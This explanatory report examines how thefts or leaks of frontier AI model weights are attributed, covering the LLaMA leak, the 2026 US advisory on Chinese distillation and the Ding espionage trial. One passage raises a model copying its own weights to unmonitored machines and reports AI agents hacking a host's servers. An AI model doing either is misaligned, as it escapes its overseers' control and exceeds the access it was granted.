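# Attributing the theft or leak of frontier AI model weights, including state involvement

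## Model weights and what it means to attribute their theft

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A leading model has billions of them, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) on their own or rented machines, and customers reach those models only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run the model without the developer. If someone takes the weights without permission, the developer and probably its government will want to know who took them and for whom. Security specialists call finding this out attribution, and most of what they know about it comes from tracing ordinary computer break-ins since the late 1990s.

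### What a thief gets

Model weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of nearly all the expensive work of building a model. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describe them as the unique product of the computing power, processed data and algorithmic refinements that go into training. In some cases, they write, a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it" (quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). Training a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an international review of research on AI risks.

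A weights file is a list of numbers, so a copy works as well as the original. A theft leaves the developer's own file in place, and the model still works for customers, which is one reason a developer might not find out.

A thief can also bypass the developer's protections. A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do this when someone runs a stolen copy on their own computer. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, called the safeguards on openly published models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and the same would apply to stolen weights.

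*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short overview by Banerjee that describes itself as hasty, points out that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and could hardly undercut the developer's prices by selling access to it. Banerjee sees more value in unreleased models, especially any that speed up AI research, because a country that had fallen behind could use one privately to catch up. Publication is some evidence against a state thief, because an activist who wants the model to be free for everyone will publish it, while a government would probably keep quiet, since being caught with a stolen American model would harm its diplomatic relations. Silence is harder to interpret, because it is consistent with theft by a state, theft by a criminal with a private buyer, or no theft at all.

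Nobody can be confident of recovering every copy of stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that a developer publishes on purpose. Hosting sites can remove the file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. Recovery is slightly more plausible after a private theft, since police could in principle seize the thief's disks, but they could not show that no other copy existed. Attribution therefore does not undo the loss, but it has other uses, and Lin lists the main ones in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. A victim who cannot say what or who is responsible will struggle to stop ongoing harm, cannot punish anyone, and so has trouble deterring the next attempt.

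### How weights get out, and what only looks like theft

Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. An outsider can do this by breaking in, and break-ins often begin with a person rather than a software flaw. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes one such case, the 2011 breach of the security company RSA. The attackers emailed small groups of junior staff a spreadsheet titled "2011 Recruitment Plan". One employee retrieved it from the junk folder and opened it, and the attackers moved from that computer to more valuable ones.

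The same case shows how attackers can reach a target through its supplier. The breach compromised SecurID, a login system that RSA sold and that governments and companies used widely. Intruders then reportedly used the stolen material to get into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. An AI developer also has many suppliers, including cloud hosts, chip makers and software vendors, and its weights may sit on machines it does not own.

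Weights can get out without a break-in. An insider, such as an employee or a contractor, can misuse legitimate access. A licensed recipient can pass on a file that the developer supplied under an agreement. Staff can also expose weights by accident, by publishing the wrong file or leaving a storage folder open to the internet. In that case there may be no thief, or only a stranger who found the exposed file. Lin considers it part of attribution to determine whether an incident was foul play or error before assigning blame for foul play.

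In practice, the insider and outsider routes can overlap. An outsider may log in with an employee's stolen password, and an employee may give an outsider access. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to consider insider help more likely when an attack required proprietary knowledge that is hard to get, and never to rule out insider help at the start.

News reports often describe two other practices as model theft, though neither involves taking the weights. One is distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but has its own weights. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six China-based AI firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

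The other practice is using somebody else's model through its normal interface without paying or asking. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them scouting for models or trying stolen access keys. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that one group of attackers sent the decoy complete instructions for planning break-ins. The researchers call this "LLMjacking" and refer to the hijacked system as "the stolen model", although the attackers had hoped to steal access to it. An owner who notices can stop the use by changing the key or closing the server, but a developer cannot stop the use of a copied file this way.

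### Which machine, which person, which sponsor

"Who did it?" can mean at least three things, which Lin distinguishes with a hypothetical case. George, who is in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer he has taken over in Arkansas. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the attack. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose boss is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks before the attack, the officer told the boss about having trouble with something at the San Francisco facility, but neither mentioned hacking.

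Identifying the responsible machine means finding Karen's computer and then George's. Technical records are the best evidence for this. Investigators examine network logs, the IP addresses the traffic came from, and any malware left behind, and they can compel an internet provider to say which subscriber had a given address. They may also have planted decoys or monitoring tools in advance. Tracing is slow when the attacker has chained several machines together, and slower still when one of them is in a country that will not help. In an insider theft, the machine may be a company laptop that was supposed to be on the network, so investigators learn very little by identifying it.

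Investigators can't tell from the logs alone who was at the keyboard, because anyone could have been using George's account. They look for habits and slips, such as a username reused years later, working hours that fit one timezone, or a way of typing. Each of these helps only if there is a record of a known person to compare it with. Rid and Buchanan describe a case where there was one. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, kept finding the handle "cpyy" in a series of break-ins. Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", and from the buildings and military hats in the pictures Hartley worked out the address of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, but report that this kind of research into online personas is highly controversial among the leading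 security firms.

The theft of an AI model's weights may one day involve no human thief. Banerjee lists the model itself among the possible thieves, copying its own weights to machines that nobody monitors. Hacking by AI agents is no longer pure speculation. CBS News mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, though its account does not suggest that the agents copied themselves anywhere.

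The sponsor is the organisation or government, if any, on whose behalf the thief acted. Technical records alone cannot identify it. Rid and Buchanan use "aperture" for the range of sources investigators can draw on. They argue that a wide aperture matters most when identifying the sponsor, which gives states with strong intelligence services an advantage over even the best private firms. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government, contractor and university networks that came to light in 1998. Defense Department analysts started with the forensic data, then added intercepted communications, human sources, and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. Only then could they attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

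Knowing how intruders got in does not establish who wanted the theft done or why, and Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as an investigation moves from the first question towards the others. Lin goes further and argues that the last step is partly a matter of law and policy. In the San Francisco attack, one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Governments have no agreed rule for choosing between them, so more facts might not settle the question. The term "state-linked" is also ambiguous. It can describe a government that ordered a theft, paid for it, helped with it, knew about it, or failed to stop it, so an accusation should specify which.

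### The public record to December 2026

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A year later there is still no confirmed public case. In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic rated at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. The report concerned their exposure to hackers from China and other countries, and neither of two articles summarising it, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), mentions an actual theft. Anthropic had conceded in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers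 using advanced techniques.

The lack of recorded cases may not mean that no theft has happened. Lin observes that investigations usually begin when a computer behaves abnormally, and copying a file need not cause that. Rid and Buchanan add that victims spend money on attribution in proportion to the damage they see, and that the hardest damage to measure is the kind where a rival slowly benefits from stolen work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from AI companies, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. These leaders ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority in the field. Several of the paper's contributors disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for or own companies that sell AI security services. The ranking also measures concern and is not evidence that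 a theft has happened.

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models from Facebook's parent company, Meta. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, and a user asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own page for the model, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing with researchers. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta also demanded that the code-hosting site GitHub take a copy down, and that the copy went offline. This did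 not stop the torrents, which did not depend on GitHub. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company's vetting seemed to have been minimal, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

Of the three questions, only the one about the person was ever really open, because there was no break-in to trace and nothing has emerged to suggest a sponsor. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the poster, who used the name "llamanon", left a unique identifier code in the files. Meta may therefore have been well able to find the person, but there is no public record of it naming anyone. The usual account, that an approved recipient passed the weights on, is very likely right, but it rests on how Meta distributed the files and not on any published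 investigation. The 2024 leak of a model from the French company Mistral, through an employee of one of its customers, was similar. Bengio and colleagues presumably do not count such cases as theft, because the developer had agreed to share the files.

A theft from inside a leading developer would be much harder to explain, and there are three main views on what should happen then. The first is that governments should name the state they believe responsible based on intelligence, even if they cannot publish all of it. The second is that they should wait for proof that outsiders can check. The third is that the developer should answer for losing the weights, whoever took them. The disagreement comes down to five questions: how much the traces of an intrusion reveal about the attacker; whether investigators can tell an insider from an outsider; whether anyone can recognise a stolen model once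 somebody else is running it; when a government must answer for a theft that it knew about and let happen; and whom a developer must tell and how soon.

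## The case for naming governments on intelligence evidence

Supporters of naming want a government with good enough intelligence to publicly accuse the responsible state, as governments already do with ordinary hacking. The closest precedent for AI models came in September 2026, when three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The accusation did not concern stolen weights, but the agencies also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew.

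### What intelligence services can see

The Moonlight Maze investigators needed intercepted messages and human sources to identify a sponsor, and a developer whose weights were stolen has neither. An intelligence service may find more evidence after a theft of weights than after most thefts, because a government that wants to use the model needs expensive chips and engineers, and has to tell those engineers something about the model.

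Intelligence also helps against false flags, in which attackers plant evidence pointing to somebody else. According to The Cipher Brief, a US national security news site, such attackers may not hope to fool intelligence services, which can look beyond the technical traces. They want the public to doubt the attribution, so that the victim's government has less support for a response.

A government can also combine what several companies know. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how evidence of a distillation campaign can be split between companies. A Chinese developer can query the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only part of the campaign. Privacy promises to customers may prevent the cloud companies from telling OpenAI what they see. Someone stealing weights could similarly leave traces at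 a developer, a cloud host and a software supplier.

The obvious alternative, prosecution, is slow and often impossible, and the thief could be using the model in the meantime. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took confidential files in 2022 and 2023, and a jury did not convict him until January 2026, even though he lived in California. Prosecutors would probably never get a hacker in Beijing into a courtroom. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a legal commentary that favours sanctions, concedes that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce under any law.

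### What naming is meant to achieve

Whether naming a state is worthwhile depends on what the government wants to achieve. Egloff and Smeets list the possible aims in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. The Dutch government gave deterrence as its aim in its cyber defence strategy, arguing that a state will calculate differently if it expects others to hold it publicly to account. The evidence for this is poor. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University group that studied what happened after disclosures about nine hacking groups. The disclosures "unequivocally failed" to deter similar behaviour, but the groups did pause their operations for a while. Egloff and Smeets call this effect friction, since an exposed group has to spend time and money replacing its tools and working out how it was caught.

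Naming can also warn other targets. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that network administrators receive far more alerts than they can handle and fix a flaw sooner when they hear that a state's intelligence service is exploiting it. AI developers would probably respond the same way. If a government announced that a foreign service had taken a rival's weights through a particular cloud supplier, other customers of that supplier would have good reason to check their own systems that day.

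A third aim is to set rules. If a government says nothing about an activity for years, others may conclude that it accepts the activity. But Egloff and Smeets argue that espionage is a bad place to start, because almost every state does it and international law has few rules on it in peacetime. They recommend objecting to things a government would not want to do itself, such as industrial espionage. Stealing weights doesn't fit neatly into either category, because weights are a company's product that armies and spies would also want. If the US government condemned the theft as a breach of the rules, others could ask whether its own agencies would steal a Chinese model given the chance.

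The best example of successful naming in Egloff and Smeets's article comes from the Netherlands. In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in the car for breaking into the organisation's network. British intelligence had tipped off the Dutch, who detained the men, took the equipment and expelled them. The Dutch government then said nothing for six months while it worked with Britain to win other countries' support. In October it held a press conference and showed copies of the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and the receipt for a taxi from GRU barracks to Moscow airport. Russia denied the accusation, but within about a day seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed it or lent diplomatic support.

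The Dutch could publish so much detail because they had caught the men in a car park, so publishing it gave away little. Egloff and Smeets write that this would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU. A theft of weights would probably be closer to that situation. The best evidence about the sponsor might be an intercepted message, and publishing it could show the other side which channel to close. An ally might also be watching the same hackers and lose sight of them. For these reasons, Egloff and Smeets think that more naming is not always better, and that a government should also consider complaining in private or keeping quiet. They add that an early public accusation can hinder a later trial. Supporters of naming can accept all of this and still hold that a government should be able to act on good intelligence without publishing it.

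### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

If outsiders can't see the evidence, they have to rely on how analysts word their conclusions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets rules for this wording in *Analytic Standards* (2015). "Likely" and "probably" mean a 55 to 80 percent chance, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. The terms for lower probabilities go down to "almost no chance", which means 1 to 5 percent.

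Confidence is a separate measure of how good the basis for the judgment is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. The security company Sophos uses definitions adapted from ODNI's. High confidence generally means analysts have consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, make few assumptions and see little chance that somebody is deceiving them. Sophos notes that such judgments can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for a higher rating. Low confidence usually means the information is fragmentary or analysts doubt its source.

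Suppose analysts write that a foreign service very likely has a copy of a model's weights, and that they have moderate confidence in this. "Very likely" means a chance of 80 to 95 percent. "Moderate confidence" indicates that a single new source could change that estimate substantially. ODNI tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The two are still related, and the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, calls it nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another and then express low confidence in that.

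Politicians and officials speak less cautiously than analysts write. ODNI's scale for analysts stops at 99 percent. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, acknowledged that complete confidence in an attribution is hard to reach, but SC Magazine also quotes him as saying that confidence is "100 percent" when the White House announces from the podium that a country did something, as it did over the hack of Sony Pictures.

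### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The advisory came after months of accusations. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee, and Google described attempts on its Gemini models without naming anyone. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, sent agency heads a memorandum, NSTM-4. CNAS quotes it as finding that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models.

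Some accounts of the memorandum were less careful about who was responsible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) named China in its headline and referred to "China-backed actors". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, from an association of security professionals, similarly attributed the campaign to China. The quoted finding does not mention government backing, and a company based in China may act without it.

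In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, and listed the models and the period for each company.

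| Company | Period given | American models listed | Said to have improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; two Gemini 2.5 previews; five GPT models from GPT-4 to GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Six Claude versions up to Fable 5; GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-5 Pro; several Gemini models; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
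| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 variants | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also said that the companies got in through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide where a request comes from, and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs that the agencies gave to American companies, such as accounts that run around the clock without human pauses and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. Providers can respond by giving suspected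 accounts slightly altered answers or quietly switching them to a weaker model. Naming here also serves to warn other targets, and this is probably the most useful part of the document for the companies concerned.

The agencies state without hedging that the companies did this, but say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". On ODNI's scale, "likely" would mean a 55 to 80 percent chance that the government knew. The agencies may not have meant the word so precisely, since the advisory is a warning to industry and CISA is not an intelligence agency. They attached no confidence level to the judgment.

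"Awareness" is also a weak charge. The agencies did not write that Beijing ordered, paid for or helped the campaigns, and whether knowing about them would make China legally responsible is a separate question. They didn't say who in the government knew, or what those people knew. A White House official had publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models when R1 came out in January 2025, so Chinese officials had certainly heard the allegation long before September 2026. The agencies presumably meant that officials knew the allegation was true, perhaps from the start, but they gave no reason for thinking so.

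### The objection that nobody can check

The advisory names companies, models, dates and methods, which is more detail than earlier US accusations gave. It does not include account records, samples of the requests or payment trails that an outsider could examine. The only footnote to the charges against DeepSeek cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the $5.6 million training cost that the agencies call misleading.

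Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek's R1 came out before most of the models on the list. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, or they may have given the wrong end date. The error is probably a slip and doesn't clear DeepSeek, but readers who can't see the records have little except the published details by which to judge the accusation.

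The US government asked for this kind of trust in October 2016, when it blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. A longer report in December included samples of the malware, but according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, it still offered little forensic evidence for the attribution. In January 2017 the intelligence chiefs gave a classified briefing to President Obama, President-elect Trump and members of Congress, and then released an unclassified report. Supporters of naming can cite the briefing as a safeguard, since politicians from rival parties saw more than the public did. It is a weaker safeguard abroad, because foreign governments have little reason to trust American politicians.

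EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends that states explain the reasoning behind an attribution while withholding some details. Egloff, in an article summarised by the University of Oxford, writes that public attributions by states and security companies often lack transparency and verifiability, and wants international institutions to help build trust in them. In the September case, even one sentence on why the agencies believed that the government knew would have helped. If the reason was an intercepted message, they could have written that they had intelligence to that effect, and if they inferred it from the size of the campaigns, they could have said so without giving anything away.

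CNAS's argument for coordination is that the three companies Anthropic named in February seemed to use similar methods. But all three bought access through commercial resellers, and similar suppliers might lead to similar methods without government involvement. Just Security points to dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Those contracts are evidence that the state benefits from the models, but they don't establish that the state knew how DeepSeek had trained them.

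### Who gains from the accusation

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation baseless and accused Washington of tying "the interests of individual companies and capital to national security", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It argued that distillation is common practice everywhere and that American companies' own reports show they distil Chinese models. The ministry did not directly deny that the six companies had distilled American models, or address the claim about government awareness. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not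 immediately reply to AP.

The complaint about commercial interest has some force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with the companies they accuse, and would gain if governments shut those companies out. They also hold most of the relevant logs, so the agencies must have depended on them to some extent. The advisory doesn't separate what the agencies learned from the companies from what they found themselves, so it is hard to tell whether it independently confirms the February accusations or partly repeats them. In the advisory's favour, the three American companies separately reported similar behaviour, and the agencies named three Chinese companies that Anthropic had not named in February.

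Interests would still be involved after a theft of weights, though they would be different. A developer whose weights were stolen would look less careless if the thief were a foreign intelligence service than if it were a contractor with a memory stick. The developer might therefore favour the first explanation without meaning to mislead anyone, and it would be its government's main source of technical evidence.

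The ministry's other main argument, that distillation is normal practice, would not apply to weight theft. Just Security admits that American developers invite a charge of hypocrisy over distillation because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. Nobody defends taking a competitor's private weights as normal practice, so a government accused of it would have to deny the facts, and its accuser would come under more pressure to prove them.

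The two acts also differ in how much harm they do. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she argued that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale and is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. CNAS is more alarmed, and argues that "policymakers cannot wait for complete information to act". It acknowledges that analysts lack the materials to measure the effect properly, which would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

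### Penalties that need no conviction

Naming a government does the accused little harm unless further action follows. NSTM-4 promised modest steps. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) mentions plans to share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices against distillation, and CNAS adds that the administration meant to hold the foreign entities accountable. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, but CNAS still described it as a proposal in June, and it appears to have gone no further. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

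The government can penalise companies without the bill. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it American technology. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Just Security calls this a relatively low threshold and argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax met it before the advisory came out. An intelligence finding that a company or institute very likely held stolen weights could probably meet it too, if officials could point to specific facts.

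The other tools are harsher, and none requires a criminal conviction:

- Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency and block a foreign company's property and dealings. An existing order of this kind, Executive Order 13694, covers hacking for commercial advantage and might already reach distillation.
- A Treasury list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex" restricts their access to American investors.
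- The Defense Department keeps its own list of Chinese military companies, under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, which leads to limits on government purchasing.

Just Security proposes applying these measures in stages, starting with the Entity List and reserving full blocking sanctions for companies that do not stop. It also recommends that the government state what a company must do to get off the lists, since the aim is to change the company's behaviour.

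It is doubtful that this works well. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.AI, for helping China's military modernisation. In September 2026 the agencies accused it of having distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by the middle of that year. The listing restricted what it could buy from American suppliers but evidently didn't stop it from reaching American models. Other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, according to research that Just Security cites. The Commerce Department had a rule against that workaround but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

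China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. According to Just Security, the most serious option would be restricting exports of critical minerals, which China has done before and for which the United States has few substitutes. Any American president deciding whether to name China will therefore weigh the accusation against trade and diplomacy. NSTM-4 came out shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing, and the advisory a few weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. Egloff and Smeets describe how such timing worked in Washington's favour in 2014, when prosecutors unsealed charges against Chinese army hackers while the two governments were preparing a summit, and cybersecurity moved up the agenda. But such timing also lets Beijing treat an accusation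 as a bargaining move, even when the intelligence behind it is good.

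## The case for waiting for proof

The opposing view is that a government should not blame another state for stealing weights until it has evidence that outsiders can check. Its supporters think that a mistake would be harmful and hard to take back, and that investigators are most likely to make one when they go from identifying the thief to blaming the thief's government. They need not think that intelligence agencies lie.

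A false accusation could seriously damage relations between governments. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in autumn 2026, the two countries agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants to keep advanced chips out of China, has written that slowing AI down worldwide "will require cooperation with China", WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. If Washington then wrongly accused Beijing of taking a frontier model's weights, Chinese officials would know that the charge was false, and might conclude that Washington wanted an excuse to act against Chinese laboratories. An accusation need not end cooperation, since Xi's visit went ahead after the September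 advisory on distillation, although that advisory mainly accused companies.

The best evidence for caution is the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. The FBI had nearly everything it could want, including his devices and online accounts. Prosecutors proved the theft, but a judge threw out the part of the verdict that tied it to China's government.

### What Ding took

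Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 to study, and Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied these documents from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted their text into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google did not notice at the time. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

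The alleged secrets in Ding's case concerned Google's own AI chips, the machines and network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. They would have helped someone build a data centre for training large models, but Ding was not charged with taking any model's weights.

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. In November, according to the indictment, he signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan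 in return for investment, and pitched the company to investors in Beijing. He sent colleagues a document saying that they knew Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China that December, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building to make it seem he was at work. Google then detected some new uploads. Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed his copies. He did not mention the about a thousand files from the year before. Google found those at the end of December, after it learned about the Beijing pitch. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

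The evidence about the Chinese government was thinner, and what the indictment describes all dates from November and December 2023. Ding circulated a presentation that cited national policies promoting AI. He drafted an application to a Shanghai "talent program", one of the state schemes that pay people to bring research from abroad, and wrote that his product would help China match international levels of computing power. According to an internal memo, Zhisuan also planned to seek government agencies and universities as customers.

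### Economic espionage and trade-secret theft

Prosecutors charged Ding under two sections of the Economic Espionage Act, both of which cover people who misappropriate a trade secret. To prove trade-secret theft under 18 USC 1832, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the act would injure the secret's owner. To prove economic espionage under 18 USC 1831, they must show that the thief intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government or its agent, as Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) explains. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count of theft and fifteen for each count of espionage. Ding faced seven counts of each, one for each category of secret.

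Neither offence requires a government to have done anything. Ding had asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused in June 2025, writing that section 1831 contains "no requirement" of that kind, according to Courthouse News. An engineer who steals a design in the hope of selling it to a foreign ministry could therefore commit economic espionage even if the ministry has never heard of him. A conviction would establish the thief's intent, but not that a state ordered, paid for or knew about the theft.

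Some readers of the verdict missed the difference between stealing to benefit a government and stealing on its behalf. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* said that Ding had stolen the material "for the benefit of" China, which is close to the wording of the law. Days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote that he had stolen it "on behalf of the Chinese government", in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). That wording makes Beijing the sponsor of the theft, which prosecutors did not have to prove. According to The Wire China, they had offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anybody.

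### How the link to the government failed

The trial lasted eleven days. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. His lawyers replied that the documents were not really secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 at issue. The jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

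A US federal judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have reached that verdict on the evidence. Chhabria decided in June that the theft convictions met this test for acquittal. On 20 August he ruled that the espionage convictions did not.

Judge Chhabria's reasoning depended on dates. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft by uploading files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the signs of his interest in the Chinese government came months later. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to work out what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state all along, and that the crime was still going on in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own laptop. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the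 download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, agreed, and said the government "could have cured" the omission "with a few sentences".

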